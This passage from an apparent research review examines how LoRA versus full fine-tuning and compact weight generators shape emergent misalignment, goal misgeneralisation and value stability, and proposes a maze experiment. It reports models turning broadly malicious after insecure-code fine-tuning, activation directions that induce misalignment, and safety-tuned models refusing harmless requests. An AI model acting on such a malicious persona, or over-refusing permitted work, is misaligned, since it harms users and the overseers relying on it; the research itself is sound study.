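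The experiments on programs varied the language, the inputs or the reward, and measured how well the resulting policies generalised. Most of the languages could not practically express a planner with an objective, so searches over them could not have produced the kind of system that the compression argument predicts. No experiment kept the language and task fixed, increased the penalty on length, and checked whether the policies began to search for ways to achieve an objective of their own.

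## What happens to a language model's dispositions when the parameterisation changes?

Language models allow a fairly direct comparison of encodings, because developers routinely fine-tune the same model on the same data in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA adjusts only a small set of parameters that generate changes to the weights. Researchers have compared how the two methods affect a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to respond in certain ways across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests or giving malicious advice.

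### A generator that edits a trained model

LoRA updates a weight matrix W by adding BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix at rank 32, B is 5,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,000, so the search adjusts 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million, a compression ratio of about 78.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the first step of gradient descent changes B by −η g Aᵀ, and therefore changes W by

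ΔW = −η g AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change W by −η g. The matrix AᵀA is this generator's version of J Jᵀ. Its rank is at most 32, so the first step changes how W responds to at most 32 of the 5,000 independent input directions. Later steps also change A, which lets the search find more useful directions.

LoRA starts from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, whereas a genome has to build a brain that hasn't learned anything yet. A small LoRA update can therefore have a large effect by strengthening something the model already contains. Hu and colleagues looked for this in one of GPT-3's weight matrices. Along the directions that a rank-4 update changed, the original weights were weak, but still about 16 times as strong as along random directions. The update was about 21 times as strong as the original weights along those same directions. They conclude that LoRA amplifies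 features that the model had learned but not emphasised.

In an extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in a generator for a model with 7.6 billion weights. The model's accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 76% to 91%. These numbers occupy 26 bytes, far too little to describe how to solve such problems, so the training must have drawn on abilities the model already had. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model store many irrelevant details of the examples, whereas the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

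LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different weights even when they perform equally well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the main directions along which each weight matrix transforms its input, before and after fine-tuning. LoRA introduced strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did. LoRA usually made a model forget less of its earlier knowledge than full fine-tuning did, but it made the model forget more at some learning rates and scaling factors. Comparisons of the two methods can therefore depend on settings unrelated to the number of searchable parameters.

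### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and never mentioned the security flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, expressing anything from misogyny to a desire to destroy humanity.

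Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether this depends on the parameterisation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. One set of runs used rank-32 LoRA and the other used full fine-tuning, with the same starting weights, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. Control runs used 6,000 secure answers to the same requests.

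They then asked each model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, sampling 100 answers to each. Another language model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was both coherent and clearly contrary to human values. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the instruction-following version of Qwen in five training runs with different random seeds:

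| Run | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full, insecure code | Full, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison pools runs 1 to 4, which gives 3,200 answers per condition. LoRA produced 109 misaligned answers (3.4%) and full fine-tuning produced 11 (0.3%). The base model, which had no training in following instructions, showed a similar gap, with 1.8% under LoRA and 0.06% under full fine-tuning. In run 4, LoRA produced no more misalignment than its control, so the effect does not always appear, even with identical data and settings.

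The LoRA runs originally used half the learning rate of the full fine-tuning runs, along with different training software and hardware. Drake and Eberstadt later repeated the LoRA training with the same script, optimiser, learning rate and type of processor as full fine-tuning. The gap remained, at 3.5% against 0.12%, but they used only one seed.

Full fine-tuning also made the model answer most questions in code, which complicates the comparison. In run 0, 702 of the 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose. The scoring never counted code as misaligned but kept it in the total, so few answers could count as misaligned. Full fine-tuning at lower learning rates left more prose. At half the usual rate, 7 of 429 coherent prose answers were misaligned (1.6%), and at about a seventh of the usual rate, 6 of 196 were misaligned (3.1%). For LoRA in run 0, 6.1% of coherent prose answers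 were misaligned. Counting only coherent prose, LoRA's misalignment rate is therefore about two to four times that of full fine-tuning at these lower learning rates, rather than ten times.

The rates are also low enough for scoring errors to matter. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the automatic judge's labels, and agreed with 60 of its 80 "misaligned" labels.

### Rank and learning rate

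If a small generator causes broad misalignment, then a larger one should cause less of it. Drake and Eberstadt found this pattern when they increased the rank of the LoRA update. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They then varied the learning rate as well. Here the first figure is the percentage of all answers that were misaligned, and the figure in brackets is the percentage of coherent prose answers:

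| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.00 (0.0) | 5.12 (8.1) |
| 0.00001 | 10.38 (15.8) | 1.25 (3.1) |
| 0.00003 | 3.75 (19.6) | 0.62 (1.7) |

The rank-1 update showed no misalignment at the lowest learning rate because it hardly learned the task. At rank 64, raising the learning rate cut misalignment in prose from 8.1% to 1.7% without changing the generator's size, so size is not the only cause of differences in misalignment. Every rank-64 run also fitted the training data better than every rank-1 run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of how far training had progressed. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe rank and learning rate as a combined dose.

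The model may first become broadly misaligned and later learn only the narrow task, much as the mouse in Elliott and colleagues' grid first headed for the corner and later for the cheese. Full fine-tuning showed no such early phase, as misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, even at the checkpoint after 11 training steps, when most answers were still prose.

The pattern also depends on the model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, learned to write more insecure code but showed only a borderline increase in broad misalignment, from 0.5% to 1.7%. In a single run, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from the same family as the main one, showed a similar contrast between LoRA, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400, and full fine-tuning, with 1 out of 160.

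### A direction for misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the change inside the model. They averaged its internal activity over misaligned answers, subtracted the average over aligned answers, and used the difference as a direction in the space of possible activity. They interpret this direction as a misaligned persona, a general character the model can adopt.

To compare the two methods, they measured the cosine between this direction and the overall change that fine-tuning caused. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. After training on insecure code, the cosine was 0.11 for rank-32 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. When they repeated the measurement on text unrelated to the misalignment tests, it was −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's cosine was higher both times but changed sign, so the order of the two methods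 is more reliable than the signs. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona by nearly as much, so that movement is not a response to the insecure examples.

To test whether the direction causes misaligned answers or only correlates with them, Drake and Eberstadt transplanted it between models. In one version, they extracted the direction from a LoRA-trained instruction model and added it to the activations of the original base model, which had received no fine-tuning. Across three seeds, 2.8% of answers were misaligned after the transplant, compared with about 1.1% when random directions of equal strength were added. A fourth seed yielded only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction.

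The direction causes misalignment in some models but not in others. Adding it to the original instruction model produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A second direction, built by contrasting answers given under "evil" and "ethical" instructions, made 11.5% of answers misaligned in the same model at the same strength. The two directions overlap only partly. The experiments are therefore evidence that some internal directions can cause broad misalignment, but not that a single direction controls it.

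### Why might a small update have a broader effect?

A malicious character would be likely to write insecure code, so making the model more like that character lowers the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt propose that this is the easiest way to lower the loss when a fine-tuning method has little capacity. With more capacity, the model can learn just the narrow habit of writing insecure code, and becoming more like the character no longer helps.

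For example, suppose strengthening the persona takes 1 unit of capacity and lowers the loss by 0.3, while learning the narrow habit takes 5 units and lowers it by 0.5. Suppose also that once the habit is learned, strengthening the persona doesn't lower the loss any further. A method with 3 units can only strengthen the persona, but one with 10 units can reach a lower loss by learning the habit. This resembles the description-length account of proxy goals, with capacity in place of the amount of data.

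Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the model's activity towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona reduced the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, which fits the idea that the narrow habit had made the persona redundant.

The persona direction was also removed from the model's activity throughout LoRA training, and normal activity was restored for the test. In three runs, this left between 0.8% and 1.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when a random direction was removed. The model still learned to write insecure code. In another three runs, the training examples were introduced as a legitimate security exercise requested by the user, and none of the 2,400 answers were misaligned. This introduction also made the model write insecure code much less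 often, so part of the improvement may come from weaker learning of the task.

Some of the measurements fit this account less well. The initial slope was also −0.37 on secure code, yet LoRA on secure code did not cause misalignment. More importantly, when both methods used the same training software and learning rate, LoRA reached a lower training loss than full fine-tuning, about 0.16 against at least 0.20. If LoRA lacked the capacity for this task, we would expect it to fit the data worse. The parameterisation might instead matter because it changes the directions in which the search moves fastest, as in the two-weight example, where the encoding changed the model's reliance on a proxy without compressing anything.

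According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a general misaligned solution is much easier to reach than a narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at a similar training loss. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, so they could not check whether full fine-tuning would find a narrower solution. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that which solution is easier to reach depends partly on the parameterisation.

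### When full fine-tuning spreads further

Full fine-tuning does not prevent emergent misalignment in general. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on openly harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of the fully fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, compared with 25–28% for LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 14% for risky financial advice and 6% for advice on extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues had also found broad misalignment in two other models after full fine-tuning on openly harmful text.

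Drake and Eberstadt hypothesise that the solution to the medical task lies close to broad misalignment, so even a method with plenty of capacity produces broad misalignment, while the solution to the insecure code task lies further away. Their direct measurement of this distance barely distinguished the two datasets. Raters' judgements of how harmful the training text looked did not explain the differences either. They found the sports advice the most openly harmful, but it had the smallest effect of the three.

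Training a model to refuse harmful requests gave the opposite pattern. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 malicious requests paired with safe replies, with no ordinary requests included. In Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning reduced harmful replies to one set of manipulative prompts from 18.3% to 0.05%, and LoRA reduced them to 0.45%. But full fine-tuning also lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 54.5% to 9.3%, while LoRA lowered it only to 53.5%. The fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

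Here the larger parameterisation produced the broader disposition, refusing almost anything, while the small generator, LoRA, produced a more specific one. Mou and colleagues attribute this to LoRA placing its changes in directions largely unrelated to those the original model uses. LoRA may also simply have changed the models less. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, LoRA left all three models more vulnerable to manipulation than full fine-tuning on the same data did.

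The two studies do not show that compact updates generally make dispositions broader or narrower. The effect seems to depend on what the model learns from the data and what it can easily reuse.

### Is it a persona at all?

Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning switches on a broad persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the examples drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to act maliciously did not produce this pattern, so Li and colleagues reject the view that fine-tuning simply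 makes the model adopt an evil persona.

They also found no single direction for misalignment. In the open-weight model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that the directions from different datasets overlap only partly, and that removing the insecure-code direction from their medical model did not reduce its misalignment.

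The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the type of task than on its topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers from three domains (medicine, finance and sport), each with four tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. For instance, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine would tend to tutor badly in finance too.

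These accounts could explain why insecure code has a weaker effect than medical advice on questions that invite advice. They do not by themselves explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because the data and the distances in the original model were the same for both. A persona could explain that gap, and so could a difference in how each method generalises from the same examples.

Apparent changes in disposition can also come from superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA at ranks 1 and 32. Training on about 40 examples of good advice then seemed to restore the model and protect it against further harmful training. But the good answers were longer than the harmful ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. Scoring is another source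 of uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that measured misalignment rates change substantially when different judges or thresholds are used on the same answers.

### Does a persona count as a goal?

A persona could meet the behavioural definition of a goal if it led a model to pursue the same outcome in different circumstances. For example, it might lead the model to seek power repeatedly and to switch methods when one was blocked.

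The experiments on insecure code do not show this. Each test was one answer to one question, with no obstacles to overcome and no later opportunity to achieve anything. In the main comparison, even LoRA training produced misaligned answers only 3.4% of the time. An occasional tendency to answer in a malicious style would explain both those answers and the other 96.6%, whereas a desire to cause harm would explain only the misaligned ones. Drake and Eberstadt therefore measured a disposition, and calling it a goal would require further evidence.

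These experiments also differ from goal misgeneralisation because the training examples were themselves harmful. As in goal misgeneralisation, though, two kinds of behaviour fit the training data: writing insecure code when asked for code, and being malicious in general. The two can be told apart only on other questions, and for one model and dataset, the parameterisation affected how often the broader behaviour appeared there. It could similarly affect whether a model learns an intended goal or a proxy, but these experiments did not test that.

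## How could one test the effect on goals directly?

A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that varied only the encoding of a reinforcement learner and then measured goal misgeneralisation. The LoRA experiments on insecure code mainly varied the parameterisation, but they measured a disposition rather than a goal. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) compares direct and indirect encodings, including HyperNEAT, but it measures how well they transfer to new tasks.

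Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured goals thoroughly but used only one architecture. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects for 100 episodes, recording which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps. The preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to each agent, one per object, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues had preferred colour, so a test with one pair of objects is a poor guide to agents' general preferences.

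Brown and Young also modelled how these preferences form. They describe an object by a list φ of its colour and shape features and give it the value φ · Sw, where w holds ten numbers that change during training and S is a fixed matrix. Training on a goal object φ_g moves w along Sᵀφ_g, so the value of any other object φ′ changes in proportion to

φ′ · S Sᵀ φ_g

This has the same form as J Jᵀ, the matrix through which a generator changes the path of a search. Brown and Young fitted one S to all their agents. Fitting a separate S to the agents with each encoding would show which features that encoding favours.

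### Mazes where two goals usually agree

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suitable test bed, which Elliott and colleagues later simplified for their mouse and cheese experiment. In the original, a mouse has 128 steps to find a piece of cheese in a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. In ordinary layouts the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves. In distinguishing layouts the cheese is placed at random, and a mouse that heads for the corner usually misses it. The experimenters can set the share of distinguishing layouts in training from 0 to 100%.

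If that share is 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the attainable reward, so training that only gets within 1% of the best possible score cannot rule out this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they show only that such a policy exists among the nearly optimal ones. Which of those policies the search finds still depends on its inductive bias, and so perhaps on the encoding.

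They kept the network and the reward the same and changed how training chose its layouts. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws layouts from a fixed mixture. Agents trained this way went for the corner until distinguishing layouts made up about 10% of the mixture. The alternative methods look for layouts with high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in distinguishing layouts, so these methods store those layouts and train on them more often. Their agents learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of the original mixture was distinguishing. The strongest version also edited stored layouts to make similar ones and calculated the best achievable return exactly. It largely prevented the failure at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

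The regret methods also have weaknesses. In a task with keys and chests, the program that edited layouts did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return from experience, because agents rarely did well enough in distinguishing layouts to show how much return they were missing. When layouts were chosen simply for low return, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible to solve, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, which shows incompetence rather than a wrong goal.

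One of their additional experiments comes close to varying an encoding. The mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, and the input marked the dish's position in either one channel or several identical ones. With one channel, even domain randomisation was fairly robust. With extra channels, agents trained with domain randomisation were much more likely to pursue the dish. The earlier two-weight example suggests why. If six inputs carry the proxy and one carries the intended feature, a direct search starting from zero sets all seven weights to 1/7, so the proxy supplies 6/7 of the output. But the extra channels changed the agent's input, which a test of encodings must hold fixed.

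### A proposed experiment

Nobody has yet run the experiment proposed below. It uses the cheese and corner mazes with domain randomisation, because the regret methods would add distinguishing layouts and could hide any effect of the encoding.

The network needs one change. A convolutional layer that covers a 15-by-15 grid with 16 channels in and out, looking at 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, has 2,304 weights because it reuses them at every position. If every position has its own weights, the layer has 518,400. The experiment should use layers of the second kind, or the "direct" arm would already contain a generator. All four arms start from the same random weights θ₀ and search for a change to them:

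1. **Direct weights.** Every weight has its own searchable number.
2. **Random subspace.** The weights are θ₀ + Pz, where P is a fixed random matrix and z has as many numbers as the generators in the other two arms.
3. **Generator suited to the cheese.** A CPPN generates the changes to the weights, as in HyperNEAT. It receives the offset between two neurons at a large scale and their absolute position at a small one. The way to the cheese depends on where the cheese is relative to the mouse, so rules that are the same everywhere should suit this goal.
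4. **Generator suited to the corner.** This is the same generator with the two scales swapped, because the way to the corner depends on where in the grid the mouse is.

The generators in arms 3 and 4 can produce the same networks, because each generator's first layer can undo the scaling. The arms differ in how easily the search finds each network.

The experimenters would first need to check whether the generators suit those goals. They would train separate agents in every arm on two easier tasks, one that rewards only the cheese, placed at random, and one that rewards only the corner. If arm 3 has no advantage over arm 4 on the first task, or arm 4 has none over arm 3 on the second, the generators need redesigning. The check would also show whether every arm can learn both goals.

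Comparing arms 1 and 2 tests whether having fewer parameters is enough to change the goal. A small generator might favour the proxy just because it is small. *A Too-Good-to-be-true Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes a method based on a similar idea. It uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts, on the assumption that such a network will mostly learn them.

Arm 2 also restricts the path of the search, but in arbitrary directions. If arms 3 and 4 give different results from arm 2, neither their size nor an arbitrary restriction can be the reason. Arms 3 and 4 have the same size and form, so comparing them tests the effect of the knowledge built into the generator.

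That knowledge could still work entirely through the optimiser's path, by making some changes to the weights faster than others. A follow-up could repeat arms 3 and 4 with the step

Δz = −η (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ g

in place of the usual one. It moves the weights by −η J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ g, which is as close to the direct step −η g as the generator allows. If the two arms then learned the same goals, the speeds were responsible.

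Sharing θ₀ addresses another difference between the optimisers' paths. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) notes that networks that directly output another network's weights can produce values in the wrong range, and often need special initialisation to train stably. Sharing θ₀ also means that the experiment tests generated changes to θ₀, like LoRA's, so testing networks generated from scratch would require a separate run.

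### Matching and scoring the agents

Each agent trains until it earns, say, 95% of the achievable return on ordinary layouts. The threshold should exclude the distinguishing layouts. If it included them and they made up 10% of training, a mouse that goes to the corner would rarely earn 95% overall, and the experimenters would discard the agents they need to count.

Arms that reach the same return can still differ in experience, because an arm that learns slowly will have seen more distinguishing layouts by the time it reaches the threshold. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing layouts, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. The experimenters should therefore score every agent at the threshold and again after a fixed number of steps, and trust a difference between arms only if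 it appears both times. All arms should also use the same discount factor. When the cheese was randomly placed in 60% of episodes, Elliott and colleagues found that raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 made their agents skip the corner-seeking phase.

To be scored, each agent runs through 100 new layouts in which it can reach both the cheese and the corner, and the shortest routes to them begin with different moves. In each layout, it may reach the cheese first, the corner first, or neither. An agent counts as pursuing the proxy if it reaches the corner first in at least 70 layouts. Fixing this threshold beforehand matters more than its exact value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined the "low reward" in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which leaves room to choose a convenient threshold after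 seeing the results.

The experiment also needs a baseline for how often agents find the cheese by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A policy that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes could have been accidental. In the proposed experiment, the agents from the preliminary check that learned only to reach the corner can provide this baseline, since any cheese they find before reaching the corner is an accident.

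Agents that often reach neither place should be counted as a separate group but kept in the total, because dropping them could make an arm full of incompetent agents look well aligned. Some competent agents may also have mixed goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) finds that one of Langosco and colleagues' networks pursues several goals depending on the context. Reporting how often each agent reaches each outcome would reveal such cases, which a single yes-or-no label would hide.

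### How many agents?

The sample size depends on the number of trained agents. Testing one agent on 100 layouts does not give 100 independent results, because they all come from the same weights. Shah and colleagues note that random effects such as the starting weights can determine which of two equally good solutions training finds.

Suppose 50% of agents pursue the corner in one arm and 20% in another. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

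n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The top of the fraction is (1.322 + 0.539)² ≈ 3.46 and the bottom is 0.09, which gives 38.5, or 39 agents per arm. Three planned comparisons, each at a third of the 5% level, would raise this to 52. Small effects are much more expensive: telling 40% from 50% takes 388 agents per arm even with a single comparison.

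The calculation assumes that about half of the direct agents pursue the corner. A pilot would have to find the share of distinguishing layouts at which this happens. That share is probably between 1% and 10%, though the change to the network could shift it. Training 39 agents for each combination of four arms and four shares, such as 0%, 1%, 3% and 10%, would take 624 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' runs with domain randomisation took about 40 minutes each on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, the experiment would take 416 processor-hours, about a third of what their main experiments used, although layers without shared weights may well be slower.

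### What would the results mean?

This table gives invented results for the share at which half of the direct agents pursue the corner. Each row shows the percentage of agents pursuing the corner if one account is right:

| Account | Direct | Random subspace | Suited to cheese | Suited to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding makes no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewer parameters favour the proxy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
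| Any regular generator favours the intended goal | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| A generator favours the goal it suits | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The account in the third row would be the most encouraging for those who hope that compact encodings lead to better goals, because a designer would not need to know which regularities matter. An increase in arm 4 would refute this account. Similar results in arms 3 and 4, despite a successful preliminary check, would count against the fourth account, because the generators would have changed how easy the two goals were to learn without changing which one the agents adopted. Equal results in arms 1 and 2 would count against a large effect of the number of parameters, but with 39 agents per arm they could not rule out a small one.

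Several accounts could be partly right. Results of 50%, 65%, 35% and 85% would suggest that having fewer parameters pushes agents towards the corner, while the generator's regularities push them either towards it or away from it. The sample would be too small to confirm the 15-point difference between the first two arms, so the experiment would have to be repeated with a larger one.

The other shares test the crossover that the description-length account predicts. Arm 3 should switch from the corner to the cheese at a lower share of distinguishing layouts than arm 1, and arm 4 at a higher one. With no distinguishing layouts, any arm 3 agents that still went to the cheese would have acquired that goal because of the encoding and their random starting weights. If the arms learned at different speeds but all switched at the same share, the encoding would have changed the agents' competence but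 not their goals.

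## Would values produced by a compact generator be more stable?

Even if a generator produces an agent that pursues the goal its designer intended, that goal might not last. Noise could damage the agent's weights, someone could alter the generator, the agent could train on something new, or it could meet a situation that calls for an exception to its usual rule. A compact generator reduces some of these threats and increases others. The relevant experiments measured skills, not values, so any conclusions about goals are inferred from results about skills.

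### Noise in the weights

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to remember a stream of binary digits. In one task, a network had to report whether the number of ones among the last n digits was odd or even. Each network was a chain of modules, and the researchers added a module whenever n increased. The modules were copies of one circuit, but training had to find the connections between them. Gradient descent adjusted these connections directly in half of the networks, while a small hypernetwork generated them in the other half.

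Once the networks could handle values of n up to 40, Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections. The networks with generated connections stayed more accurate, although the difference was significant only in modules with fewer than 60 neurons. Redundancy might explain this, because the generated connections repeated a few patterns within and across modules, so random errors in many similar connections may partly cancel out.

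But the noise had the same total size for both kinds of network, while their weights differed in scale. Suppose the generated network's weights have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 20 and the direct network's weights have a length of 10. Noise of length 5 is then 25% of the generated weights' length and 50% of the direct weights' length, so the generated network could look more robust only because its weights were larger.

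The method also changes each connection less in large modules. A module of 20 neurons receives 400 connections from its neighbour, and a module of 80 receives 6,400. Noise of length 4.6, spread across these connections, changes a typical one by 0.23 in the small module and 0.06 in the large one. This may partly explain why both kinds of network became more robust as the modules grew.

Generating the weights does not guarantee robustness either. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved CPPNs that wire the nervous system of a simulated animal. In early trials without noise, some controllers did their task well, but small disturbances made their neural activity swing widely. The researchers added noise during evolution to discourage such controllers.

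Hamidi and colleagues measured accuracy on memory tasks. Damage that changed an agent's goals but left its skills intact would be more worrying, and a memory task cannot detect it. A developer who still has the generator can undo any damage by regenerating the weights, but restoring a backup of directly trained weights would work just as well.

### Drift inside the generator

Consider again a network with 10,000 weights and a generator with 100 parameters. A small change to the generator can move the weights in at most 100 independent directions. Now suppose that something pushes the weights in a random direction. By symmetry, each of the 10,000 perpendicular directions receives the same share of the push's squared length on average, so the expected share in the reachable directions is

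100 / 10,000 = 1%

The share varies little around this average, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. Because the share is about 1% of the squared length, the reachable part is about 10% as long as the whole push. If only the generator's parameters can change, the other 99% of the squared length, which would affect a direct search, has no effect.

This protects against random pushes, but training does not push in random directions. A useful generator can produce the changes that its tasks require, and these may include changes to the agent's goal. If a generator can express both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", training inside it can still turn one agent into the other. Ordinary gradient descent on z can also enlarge the part of the push that gets through, because it multiplies the gradient by J Jᵀ. The 1% figure applies only to small steps, because the reachable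 directions change as the weights move along a curved surface.

The restriction also blocks corrections. If the agent has the wrong goal and the change that would fix it lies in a random direction, 99% of that change's squared length is out of reach.

Changing the generator itself is riskier than changing a weight. Suppose that raising one of the 100 parameters by 0.01 moves every weight up or down by 0.01. The weights then move a total distance of

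0.01 × √10,000 = 1

In a direct encoding, changing a single weight by 0.01 moves the network's weights by only 0.01 in total. In a compact generator, changing one number can shift the entire network, and the size of the shift depends on how the generator scales its parameters. Whether the agent survives such a shift depends on how the generator is organised.

### Canalisation

In developmental biology, canalisation is the process by which some features become resistant to genetic change, so that mutations mostly produce other kinds of variation. For example, people vary a lot in height, but a person's two legs are nearly always about the same length, because mutations tend to change both legs together.

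In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) looked for canalisation in Picbreeder, the website where people bred pictures. They took 13 images and slowly varied each connection in the CPPNs that generated them. One image shows an object that casts a shadow, with a spotlight behind it. Some connections changed only the size of the object, some only the shadow and some only the spotlight. Others made the object and its shadow grow or shrink together, as they would if the light were real.

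All 13 images had some orderly variations of this kind, but CPPNs do not guarantee them. In the "Dolphin" image, most connections changed the eye, snout, head and water together. Huizinga and colleagues judged the effects by eye because there was no objective measure of canalisation for pictures. For the spotlight image, they checked their labels against those of independent online workers, who mostly agreed.

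Among 9,585 Picbreeder genomes, more modular genomes tended to have more published descendants, but the correlation was only 0.026. This is statistically significant in such a large collection, but modularity explains less than 0.1% of the variance in the number of descendants.

Canalisation seems to depend on past selection pressures. Huizinga and colleagues describe an earlier model by Kouvaris and others, in which an abstract insect had front wings, hind wings and antennae, each made of several parts. The environment kept changing which organs were useful, but an organ was useful only if it was complete. Under the right rate of change, the insects evolved so that a mutation added or removed a whole organ, never part of one. Evolution had linked the features that were always needed together, while leaving those that often changed easy to change.

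If goals behave similarly, a developer could make a goal harder to alter by keeping it constant during the search while varying the agent's body, senses and surroundings. Changing the goal frequently would make it easy to switch, which might suit a developer who expects to correct it later.

Orderly variation can also make a changed goal harder to notice. A random change to a disorderly generator will probably make the agent incompetent, which is easy to see. But if the generator is orderly, the agent might competently go to the corner instead of the cheese, just as changing one connection in the Picbreeder skull closed an eye without spoiling the face. No experiment has tested this with an agent.

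### One generator for a growing nervous system

Fehrman and colleagues evolved simulated animals that had to keep a behaviour working while their nervous systems grew. The animals had to either swim along with moving stripes or approach a light. The researchers used a version of HyperNEAT in which the CPPN also receives the animal's age. The number of neurons between the senses and the muscles grew from 80 to 164 in one kind of animal and from 20 to 296 in the other. The neurons also moved and responded faster with age. The researchers set this growth in advance and evolved the wiring.

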